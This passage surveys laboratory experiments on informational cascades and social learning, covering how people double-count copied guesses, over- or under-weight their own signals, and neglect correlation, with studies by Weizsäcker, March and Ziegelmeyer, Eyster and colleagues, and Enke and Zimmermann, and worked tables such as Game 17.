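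Anderson and Holt's "counting" is a different error from naive counting. A person who counts in their sense works out which balls earlier people drew and leaves out guesses made in a cascade, but forgets that a b is stronger evidence than an a. A naive counter may know how strong the evidence from each ball is, but treats cascade guesses as if they revealed balls. With these urns, a single opening B starts a cascade, because a second person who draws an a should still say B. After B, B, B, B, a person making Anderson and Holt's error counts one b, while a naive counter counts four. The 41 wrong guesses are therefore evidence that people neglect the strength of signals, but little evidence about whether they double-count.

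### "Follow your own signal"

Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, argued that Anderson and Holt's subjects had done well mainly because most of their decisions were easy. In the sessions with unequal urns, they identified 79 decisions in which Bayes' rule and counting disagreed. Bayes' rule matched 39 of these decisions, while the rule "follow your own signal" matched 52. Subjects followed Bayes' rule in 21 of the 30 decisions where it agreed with their own signal, but in only 18 of the 49 where it required them to go against it.

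Huck and Oechssler also noticed that, in every case that could arise with those urns, a person could guess correctly just by checking whether the share of b's among the known balls was closer to 1/7 or to 2/7. Some correct guesses may therefore have come from people who never used Bayes' rule.

Huck and Oechssler had turned to these data because of the results of an experiment they ran in the final exam of a microeconomics course that had covered Bayesian decision-making. Each of 63 students got one of three tasks, in which state A initially had a 49 percent chance. The students read what earlier people had chosen, how accurate those people's signals were, and that all of them had decided rationally. Without that assurance, as in an ordinary experiment, a subject may go against the majority simply because they doubt that the others reasoned well. The right answer was worth about 5 percent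 of the course grade.

| Earlier choices | Accuracy of earlier signals | Student's own signal | Right answer | Students who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | a, 90% accurate | B | 6 of 21 |
| A, A | 60% | b, 65% accurate | A | 7 of 21 |
| B, B, B, B | 60% | a, 65% accurate | A | 16 of 21 |

Overall, 29 of the 63 answers were right, or 46 percent (the paper's text gives 53). Forty-five answers, or 71 percent, matched the rule "follow your own signal". No student explained the first or second task correctly, and only three explained the third correctly. About 40 percent either considered only their own signal or gave it too much weight.

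The third task is unusual because naive counting gives the wrong answer. After the first B, the second person would have said B with either signal, so the four B's reveal only one b signal. The student's own a signal is slightly stronger than that b signal, which makes the odds of A about 1.2 to 1. Someone who counted the four B's as four b signals would put the odds of A at about 1 to 3 and answer B. Only five students answered B, so naive counting was not the main problem in this exam. But the sixteen correct answers don't show that students noticed the cascade, since following one's own signal gives the same answer.

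The exam probably understates people's ability. The right answer was better by 51 percent to 49 in the first task and by 54 to 46 in the second, so a student could hardly find it without doing the arithmetic. The students also couldn't practise, although practice may not help much. Anderson and Holt's subjects played 15 rounds with feedback, and in the sessions Huck and Oechssler compared, they made 84 of 108 decisions correctly in the first two rounds and 89 of 108 in the last two.

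### How many steps ahead do people think?

To notice that a guess may be a copy, people have to consider what the guesser inferred from the previous guess, and each additional person in line can add another step of reasoning.

Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, studied this by charging people a small price for their private signal, a ball drawn from the urn. With the standard urns, nobody after the first person should pay. A second person who has heard A wins two times in three by saying A. Buying a ball doesn't improve these odds, because an *a* ball leads to the same guess and a *b* ball only produces a tie. The third person can infer that the second had no reason to buy, so the second guess gives no new information and the third person faces the same choice.

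Subjects bought far more signals than this. Someone who counted every choice as a signal would have no reason to do so, since hearing more A's would only make them surer of A. Buying makes sense for someone who suspects that earlier people guessed badly, and subjects do seem to have overestimated how often others made mistakes.

Kübler and Weizsäcker then estimated a separate error rate for each step of reasoning. The error rates rose significantly at higher steps, and subjects used only short chains of reasoning. A person who stops reasoning early may learn from other people's guesses without considering that those people were also learning from guesses. They can distrust each guess and still count a row of copied guesses as separate pieces of evidence.

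### Do people follow others when it pays?

Refusing to follow others may be reasonable if the people ahead make mistakes. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) therefore compared subjects' choices with those that would have earned them the most, given how the others actually behaved. The data came from 13 experiments, and the main regression used 21,670 decisions.

The method groups decisions made in the same situation, meaning the same experiment, earlier guesses and private signal, and counts how often the signal was wrong in each group. If it was wrong more than half the time, people in that situation should have gone against it. If people understood their situation on average, the share who went against their signal should pass one half at the point where the signal is wrong half the time.

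Weizsäcker found that the average person went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1. People followed others only 44 percent of the time when doing so was the better choice. In these situations they won 53 percent of the available prizes, and they would have won 50 percent by tossing a coin.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that this method makes people look worse than they are. Many situations occurred only a few times, so the share of wrong signals in a group depended partly on luck. In four experimental treatments, the raw shares implied that the first person in line should guess against their own ball, which can't be right because nobody has guessed before them. Subjects knew how accurate the signals were, so they had no reason to respond to this chance variation.

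To show how inaccurate Weizsäcker's measure can be, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated how people would choose if they understood their situation correctly and made only occasional logit mistakes. In one version, these hypothetical people made the better choice 88 percent of the time when they should follow others. Weizsäcker's measure put the figure at only 61 percent, so they seemed reluctant to follow others although they had no such bias.

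Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis using the true accuracy of the signals, and estimated only how people chose. Their dataset of 30,683 decisions overlapped with Weizsäcker's by about 95 percent. The average person now went against their own signal once it had a 61 percent chance of being wrong, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. When people should have followed others, they did so 60 percent of the time and earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have earned. When they should have kept to their own signal, they did so 92 percent of the time and earned 93 percent of what the best choice would have earned.

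The bias is smaller in the reply's analysis but still present, and both analyses reject the hypothesis that people understand their situation correctly on average. The true-accuracy figures are more reliable because the older measure shows a bias even in people who have none.

Some of the remaining reluctance to follow others may be deliberate. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, compared people whose guesses later subjects would see with people whose guesses stayed private. Both groups had signals that were right two times in three. When following others was only slightly better than following one's own signal, 73 percent of people with private guesses followed others, compared with 45 percent of people with public guesses. March and Ziegelmeyer think people with public guesses partly wanted to help later subjects by revealing their own signals. If so,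 a person who follows their own signal may still have read the earlier guesses correctly.

### A strong signal against a long run

To test whether people trust a run of identical choices too much, an experimenter has to create situations in which they should not follow it. March and Ziegelmeyer did this by giving some subjects much better signals than the people they were watching had.

In each group, seven people publicly guessed whether the state was blue or orange. Blue had a 55 percent chance at the start, and their signals were right 14 times in 21. Eight others watched these guesses and made their own privately, with signals that were right 12, 14 or 18 times in 21, depending on the part of the experiment. Subjects guessed repeatedly in each round as the public history grew, and the watchers made more than 10,000 guesses in total.

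A signal that is right 18 times in 21 gives odds of 6 to 1. A run of public guesses gives weaker evidence than that, however long it is, because people soon start to copy. From the actual guesses, March and Ziegelmeyer estimated that a run contained at most about two of the weaker, 2-to-1 signals, which together give odds of roughly 4 to 1. Watchers with the 6-to-1 signal should therefore never have followed the others. Someone who counted every guess as a signal would abandon the 6-to-1 signal once the contrary guesses led by three, because three 2-to-1 signals give odds of 8 to 1.

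| Lead of contrary guesses | Went against a strong signal | Went against a weak signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–6% | 53% |
| 2 | 12–26% | 79–85% |
| 3 | 25–47% | 86–91% |
| 4 | 47–52% | 88–94% |
| 5 or more | 50–57% | 93–94% |

Once guesses against their own signal outnumbered guesses for it by four, about half of the watchers abandoned a strong signal that would have been right 61 to 74 percent of the time, depending on its colour. On average, they would have earned more without seeing the others' guesses.

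With weak signals, watchers made the opposite mistake and overrated their own signal. They should have followed a single guess that contradicted it, since the odds were often about 1.75 to 1 in favour of doing so, but only about half did. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer also found both mistakes in their earlier study with the same kind of design, *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (2012), where naive herding cost people much more than overrating their own signal did.

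People vary widely around the averages. In the 2018 experiment, about a third of the watchers made roughly the right use of others' guesses, a little over a third followed them too readily, and just under a third followed their own signals too often.

People might herd excessively because they misread others' choices, or because they combine probabilities badly even when they know exactly what everyone drew. March and Ziegelmeyer tested this in three further experiments by changing what the watchers saw.

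| What the watchers saw | Followed others too much | Followed own signal too much |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's signals | 14% | 32% |
| Guesses by computers that used Bayes' rule | 44% | 16% |
| Guesses by other subjects | 34% | 49% |

Even when watchers could see others' signals directly, those with a strong signal of their own gave it up too early, on average when it was still 1.4 times as likely to be right as wrong. Misreading choices cannot explain this part of the error. But herding became worse when watchers saw the computers' guesses instead of signals. They knew that the computers followed Bayes' rule, so they had no reason to doubt the computers' competence, and the natural explanation is that they treated copied guesses as new evidence. When the guesses came from other people, watchers distrusted them, which offset some of this error but also led those with weaker signals to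 follow others too little.

### How one person can make both mistakes

Earlier experiments show a similar pattern, which *Behavioral Social Learning* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2009) lists among the main regularities of the literature. People with weak contrary signals often break short runs they should join, while people with strong contrary signals often follow long runs they should break.

These findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. The first is how much weight another person's guess should get relative to one's own ball. The second is whether a later guess should count at all, given what earlier guesses have already revealed. A person can give others' guesses too little weight and still fail to notice that later guessers are copying earlier ones.

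Suppose everyone in the two-urn game counts each earlier guess as 0.4 of a ball and adds the guesses up as though they were independent. This is close to Goeree and colleagues' estimate that subjects counted their own ball about 2.5 times. A person with a b will then say B after one or two A's, but A after three. If the first three guesses are all A, they therefore reveal balls, and the rest are copies.

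| A's in a row | Correct odds of A | Odds as this person sees them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 8 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 20 | 8 to 1 | 256 to 1 |

After two A's, this person trusts the others too little and wrongly follows their own b signal. After ten A's, they trust the others too much. With a private signal favouring B by 12 to 1, they should say B but would say A.

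The person undervalues every guess, but the early people still end up with too much influence because later guesses copy theirs. After twenty A's, the first three balls should count as three, but the guesses based on them, together with the later guesses that copy those, count as eight.

### Why two options reveal so little

Another person might overrate their own ball just as much as this one but understand copying. This second person works out the correct odds from the guesses, then gives them 0.4 of their proper weight. With a b, both people guess B after one or two A's and A after three or more. The first thinks the case for A keeps getting stronger, while the second knows that it has stopped, but they always make the same guess as long as the run is unbroken and everyone's ball is equally strong. The experimenter therefore can't tell which of them double-counts from such rounds, however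 many there are.

A naive counter and someone who reads choices correctly could differ after somebody breaks a run, but the correct reading depends on why people break runs. Suppose four people say A, the fifth says B, and the sixth draws a b. A naive counter sees four a's against two b's and puts the odds of A at 4 to 1. Under Goeree and colleagues' plain logit estimate, the correct odds are about 0.8 to 1, so B is slightly better. But someone who thinks the fifth person merely slipped should still say A, even without double-counting. The wrong guess also costs very little here, which makes it hard to tell a misunderstanding from carelessness.

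People's beliefs can change while their guesses stay the same, so asking how confident they are helps. In *Fragility of Information Cascades*, Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) had a group with less accurate signals guess in sequence while a better-informed group watched. In the published version, which has the same title, subjects became more confident with each further guess in a cascade. Their confidence should stay the same in a true cascade, but subjects still broke the run 15 percent of the time after five or more identical guesses, so each further guess carried a little information. Some increase in confidence was therefore correct, and only the size of the increase can show double-counting.

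Experimenters can get around the problem either by giving the observer a stronger signal than the people in the run, as March and Ziegelmeyer did, or by letting everyone enter a number instead of choosing A or B.

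## How much do people double-count when their entries reveal their reasoning?

When people enter a number instead of choosing between A and B, different ways of reasoning usually lead to different entries. An experimenter can then see whether someone has counted an early signal twice, even if everybody agrees. Eyster and colleagues had people enter numbers in their 2018 experiment, and made the task simple enough that anyone who understood it could do it without Bayes' rule.

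### Adding up coin tosses

The 168 subjects, students at University College London, played in groups of twelve. On each person's turn, a computer tossed a coin 100 times and privately showed them the number of heads minus the number of tails. This difference was their signal, with a standard deviation of 10. They also saw every entry from earlier periods, and had to enter the sum of all the signals from those periods plus their own. An exact answer earned £24, and each unit of error took off 25 pence, so an error of 96 or more earned nothing. The sums work like the log-odds of exact forecasts.

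In half of the sessions, one person moved per period for 24 periods. The correct rule in any such sequence is to add one's own signal to the latest entry, and about 75 percent of entries followed it. From the third period on, when naive counting gives a different entry, correct entries outnumbered those that exactly matched naive counting by 14 to 1.

Even so, after the third period people hit the target only 17 percent of the time, because somebody ahead of them had usually made a mistake. Of the entries that missed, 72 percent missed in the direction that naive counting predicts. People earned £18.25 on average. They would have earned £16.99 using only their own signals, and £18.51 if they had reduced what they inferred from others' entries by 31 percent.

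In one game, several people added up all the earlier entries and pushed the numbers above 1,800, until later players returned to entries near zero. Eyster and colleagues also simulated a line of 48 moves with roughly the mixture of rules they had observed. The last person earned £8.26 on average, and would have earned £11.87 by adding up only their own four signals. A few naive counters can therefore substantially reduce earnings late in a long line, although the simulated players never deliberately correct absurd entries.

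### Four people at a time

In the other sessions, four people moved in each of six periods, so they had to subtract earlier entries to avoid double-counting. The correct rule for the third period, derived earlier, is to add up the second-period entries, subtract three times the sum of the first-period entries, and add one's own signal. Thirty-five percent of third-period entries matched this exactly, which is a lot for an unintuitive rule. In the last three periods the share fell to 10 percent. From the third period on, naive entries outnumbered correct ones by about 3 to 2, and 60 percent of entries fitted none of the simple rules that Eyster and colleagues considered.

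The results were far worse than in the line. By the last period the average entry was more than 600 away from zero, although the true sums were mostly between 10 and 70 away. People earned £14.93 on average, but would have earned £18.32 by entering their own signals. In the last three periods, those figures were £8.90 and £16.60. The best adjustment would have been to shrink what they took from others by 98 percent, which means ignoring others almost entirely.

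Because the signals came from random tosses, a regression of entries on signals shows how much each early signal influenced the entries; each signal should count once.

| Period of the entry | Estimated weight on a first-period signal | Weight under naive counting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 125 |
| 6 | 19.6 | 625 |

The last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.4, but clearly far above 1 and far below 625. So people double-counted heavily, though less than fully naive counters would. Some subtracted and others pulled the numbers back towards zero, but too few did either to prevent the double-counting. On average, people showed no sign of subtracting. In the third period, the estimated weight on first-period entries was 0.09, when it should have been −3.

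Each group played three games, and nobody learned the right answers until the end. Among entries from the third period on, the number that were exactly correct rose from 4 out of 112 in the first games to 20 out of 112 in the second and 29 out of 112 in the third. Naive entries fell from 28 to 21. Some people evidently worked out the logic for themselves, but the entries as a whole did not become less extreme.

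### When the correct rule gives the worst answer

Game 17, which Eyster and colleagues print in full, helps to explain why. In the first period, all four people entered their own signals, which summed to −18. In the second period, each should have added their own signal to −18. Two did, but one entered −36 instead of −24 and another entered 2 instead of −2, so the second-period entries summed to −72 instead of −64.

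A naive counter in the third period adds everything and gets −18 − 72 = −90. The correct rule gives −72 − 3 × (−18) = −18. The eight signals actually summed to −10. The rule removes the double-counting but not the two slips, which total −8.

| Own signal in period 3 | Target | Correct rule | Naive counting | Actual entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −14 | −22 | −94 | −24 |
| −8 | −18 | −26 | −98 | −98 |
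| +6 | −4 | −12 | −84 | −12 |
| −6 | −16 | −24 | −96 | −96 |

The third player followed the correct rule, and the second and fourth counted naively. The third player's entry missed by 8 and was worth £22, while each naive entry missed by 80 and was worth £4. Entering only one's own signal would have been worth £21.50.

The error of −8 would have stayed in the total without growing if everyone after the second period had applied the rule. It grew because a reader who applies the rule in the fourth period wrongly assumes that all four third-period players started from −18. That reader infers a signal of −80 from the entry of −98, and a signal of −78 from the entry of −96. The running total under the rule is then −176, while the true sum is −22. By the sixth period, the total under the rule was −2,056 and the true sum was −12. One player who had drawn +10 applied the rule correctly, entered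 −2,046 and made the largest error of the game.

A reader who recovers signals exactly therefore relies on everyone else having reasoned exactly, and inherits their errors if they did not. But the entries in Game 17 also give the reader a reason to suspect an error. A signal of −80 would mean 10 heads in 100 tosses, which practically never happens. If the second player was counting naively from −90, the signal was −8, which is what that player actually drew. A fourth-period reader who treated the two extreme entries as naive and the other two as correct would put the total at −32, only 10 away from the true total.

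Like an observer of the urn game after a surprising B, this reader asks how people choose as well as what they saw. Few players seem to have gone that far. In the last three periods, no entry matched the best reply to a group of only naive counters. The model estimates suggest that people allowed somewhat for others' errors in the four-person games, but that most people in the line acted as though nobody ahead of them had made any.

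### Double-counting or distrust?

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, found something quite different. In their experiment, also at University College London, 119 people, mostly students, stated the probability that a good was worth 100 instead of 0. Each person saw a private signal that was right about 70 percent of the time. People moved one at a time, usually in lines of four or ten, and everyone after the first stated a probability twice, once after seeing the earlier statements and again after seeing their own signal. The first answer reflects only what they had learned from others.

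Typical subjects gave their own signal almost exactly the right weight. They gave each earlier person's signal a weight of about 0.49, and they weighted early signals no more heavily than late ones.

Thirty other subjects saw a series of signals directly, with nobody else involved. They weighted them all about equally and close to correctly, so the discount in the main experiment was related to learning from other people. Angrisani and colleagues call it overconfidence, meaning that people trust their own reading of a signal more than someone else's. Some distrust was reasonable, since 6 percent of the second answers moved in the wrong direction after the new signal. But if people had made only that kind of mistake, each earlier signal should still have had a weight of about 0.87.

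The equal weights don't prove that people worked out what the others had seen. Suppose everyone gives earlier signals half weight, and the first two signals are both worth +1 in log-odds. The first person states 1. The second starts from 0.5 and, after adding their own signal, states 1.5. The third should start from 1, which is half the sum of the two signals and also the midpoint between the second person's starting point and statement. In general, a running average of the public statements, with the latest weighted most, gives the same starting points. A person who averages this way can avoid giving early signals extra influence without thinking about signals.

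Angrisani and colleagues conclude that their data are inconsistent with any model of redundancy neglect. This seems right for the typical person in a line. Eyster and colleagues also found that most people in a line did not double-count, and that the influence of early signals did not grow. But Angrisani and colleagues estimated the median subject's behaviour, which can hide a minority of naive counters, and they didn't test any arrangement in which people have to subtract. The two experiments disagree about whether people in a line discount what others know. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that adding whole numbers was the easier task, so people were more willing to trust that those ahead of them had done it correctly.

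### Seeing more people and learning less

Naive counters, as explained earlier, should do worse in the long run when they see more of the people before them. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) tested this with 1,040 online workers in lines of 40. Each person guessed which of two states was true, using a private signal and some of the earlier guesses. They had a 25 percent chance of seeing each earlier guess in sparse networks and a 75 percent chance in dense ones. A guess between two options reveals little about a person's reasoning, but comparing results across the two kinds of network can still test the models.

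Before collecting any data, Dasaratha and He chose to measure the accuracy of the last eight people in each line. These people were right 77.9 percent of the time in the sparse networks and 73.3 percent in the dense ones. A person who correctly used only their own signal would be right 69.2 percent of the time, so the gains over the private signal were 8.7 and 4.1 percentage points. With 130 lines of each kind, the difference between the sparse and dense networks has a p-value of 0.024, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from under one point to nearly nine.

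Perfectly rational people would have been right at least 96.8 percent of the time near the end of the line in a dense network, so they could not have done much better in a sparse one. Naive counters would have been right about 88 percent of the time in sparse networks and 78 percent in dense ones. The subjects did worse than either model predicts, partly because they followed their own signals far more often than naive counters would. But they did better in sparse networks than in dense ones, as naive counting predicts.

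It also didn't come from people being more willing to follow others in one kind of network. The last eight people went against their own signals 138 times in the sparse networks and 136 times in the dense ones. When they did, they were right 82 percent of the time in the sparse networks and 71 percent in the dense ones. The earlier guesses were less reliable when more people had been copying the same few predecessors.

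A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. The first 32 people in each line saw only their own signals, so their guesses shared no sources. The later people saw either a quarter or three-quarters of those guesses on average. This time the people who saw more guesses did better, with 72.5 percent right compared with 68.2 percent. If longer lists had simply confused people, those who saw more should have done worse here too.

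### Would people rather see a signal or the guesses?

In *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), 128 subjects, mostly students in Edinburgh, played the urn game in groups of four. Everyone after the first person had to choose between seeing a ball, which was right two times in three, and seeing all the earlier guesses.

For the third person, two independent guesses are worth no more than one ball, because four times in nine they disagree and are useless, which cancels the benefit of having two. If earlier people make any mistakes, the ball is better. Yet 59 percent of people in third place chose to see the guesses, as did 84 percent in fourth place. For the fourth person, three independent guesses would have been right 74 percent of the time. But some people in third place had copied, and some people had guessed against the information they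 chose, so a fourth person who followed the guesses was right only 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for the ball.

Duffy and colleagues attribute the choice in fourth place partly to redundancy neglect. This is weak evidence, because the guesses were worse by only half a percentage point, a difference subjects could hardly have noticed. The choice in third place is a clearer mistake, but it mainly shows that people overlooked the chance of a tie.

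The experiment is more useful as a check on the finding that people trust their own signals too much. Duffy and colleagues point out that in the standard urn game following others is usually the better choice, so most mistakes have to come from following one's own signal. In their own data the ball was always at least slightly better, so mistakes had to come from following others. Neither design on its own can show that people generally prefer one kind of information.

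People also misjudge how informative a single guess is, even when there is nothing to double-count. In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) paid 600 people either $1.25 or 5 cents for each correct judgement of whether a screen of 225 balls had more orange or more purple ones. The better-paid group was right 69 percent of the time and the other group 63 percent. Another 393 people estimated these figures at 60 and 57 percent on average, and only 55 percent of them expected the better-paid people to be more accurate. When they saw one guess from each pay group and the two disagreed, 42 percent gave more weight to the better-paid person's guess.

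Given the accuracies that these subjects assumed, their average beliefs after seeing two guesses were close to what Bayes' rule implies, so their main error was underestimating the sources' accuracy. Dasaratha and He see this as part of a wider tendency to underrate other people's information. They also cite *Not Learning from Others* by Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2022), which studies pairs who learn relevant facts separately and can share them. Underrating others' information can partly cancel double-counting, so a roughly correct final belief is poor evidence of correct reasoning.

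### Can people learn to notice a shared source?

Double-counting can occur without a social setting. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had people estimate an unknown number from messages that partly repeated one another. In one version, four computers each drew a noisy signal. The first message was the first computer's signal, and each of the other three was the average of that signal and a different computer's signal. To recover another computer's signal, a person only had to double its message and subtract the first one.

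In one round the four signals were −446, −1,374, −1,377 and −1,475, with an average of −1,168. The messages were −446, −910, −911.5 and −960.5, with an average of −807, because the first signal was in all of them. People who saw the four signals directly gave a median estimate of −1,168. Those who saw the overlapping messages gave −912.5. (Full Bayesians would also have allowed for the known range of the unknown number, which neither group did, so the comparison between the groups is what matters.)

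Enke and Zimmermann measured the error on a scale where 0 means that a person fully corrects for the overlap between messages and 1 means that they ignore it. In the main version, the median was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with independent ones. When the stakes were tripled, the median with overlapping messages was almost the same, at 0.65, and people didn't improve over ten rounds. In a model with two types of people, about 17 percent of subjects were close to 0 and the rest were at about 0.8.

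The error nearly disappeared when the problem was simpler or when people were directed towards the independent signals underlying the messages. The median was 0.00 in a less complex version and 0.02 in a version called *Alternating*. Many people can evidently do the subtraction once they see that it is needed. This fits the four-person coin game, where more entries became correct with practice even though nobody received feedback.

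None of these experiments taught a whole group the subtraction rule and then let its members watch one another. Game 17 suggests that teaching only a few members could backfire, since the rule is right only if the others use it too. Showing people the underlying signals avoids this problem, because they no longer have to infer the signals from anyone's choices.

Agranov and colleagues found that people with the same public data did better when they could also see one another's choices, despite the risk of counting those choices as extra evidence. Their groups of eight guessed an urn's colour over twenty rounds. People relied on others' guesses mostly when the numbers of red and green balls were so close that it was hard to tell which was ahead. They seem to have used the guesses to check their own counting.

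### Is adding numbers like ordinary social inference?

These results may not tell us much about diners, patients or investors, since few people outside a laboratory add up strangers' coin tosses. Eyster and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They note that the experiment might overstate the problem, because people may be better at noticing shared sources when they watch others reveal real opinions, or understate it, because the experiment may make the logic clearer than any real situation does.

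Part of the objection is convincing. Entries in the coin game had no practical upper limit, and a person who was 96 away from the target lost as much as one who was 2,000 away. This made a nineteenfold weight on early signals possible, though it might not be elsewhere. The students also saw only numbers, while people in conversation can say where they heard something. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl gave noisy clues to members of a real social network. The clues travelled at most two steps through conversations and lost accuracy on the way. Information that doesn't travel far has fewer chances to come back by a second route. Mobius and colleagues also consider an alternative to naive counting, in which listeners remember the source of each clue and so can avoid counting it twice.

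People also make this error in tasks that don't involve adding. Dasaratha and He's subjects guessed between two options, and they learned less when the guesses they saw had more sources in common. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments in which people exchanged information with other people or with a mixture of people and artificial players. Most of the inferences fitted a naive account, in which people ignore the dependence between what different neighbours tell them.

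The groups still did fairly well. Fränken and colleagues simulated learners who assumed that everyone else was rational. These learners made systematic mistakes about where people's noisy messages came from, much like the player in Game 17 who entered −2,046. Fränken and colleagues argue that naive learning takes little computation and is surprisingly robust. That may hold in their networks, but naive learning clearly failed with four people per period, where the average student would have earned £3.39 more by ignoring everyone else.
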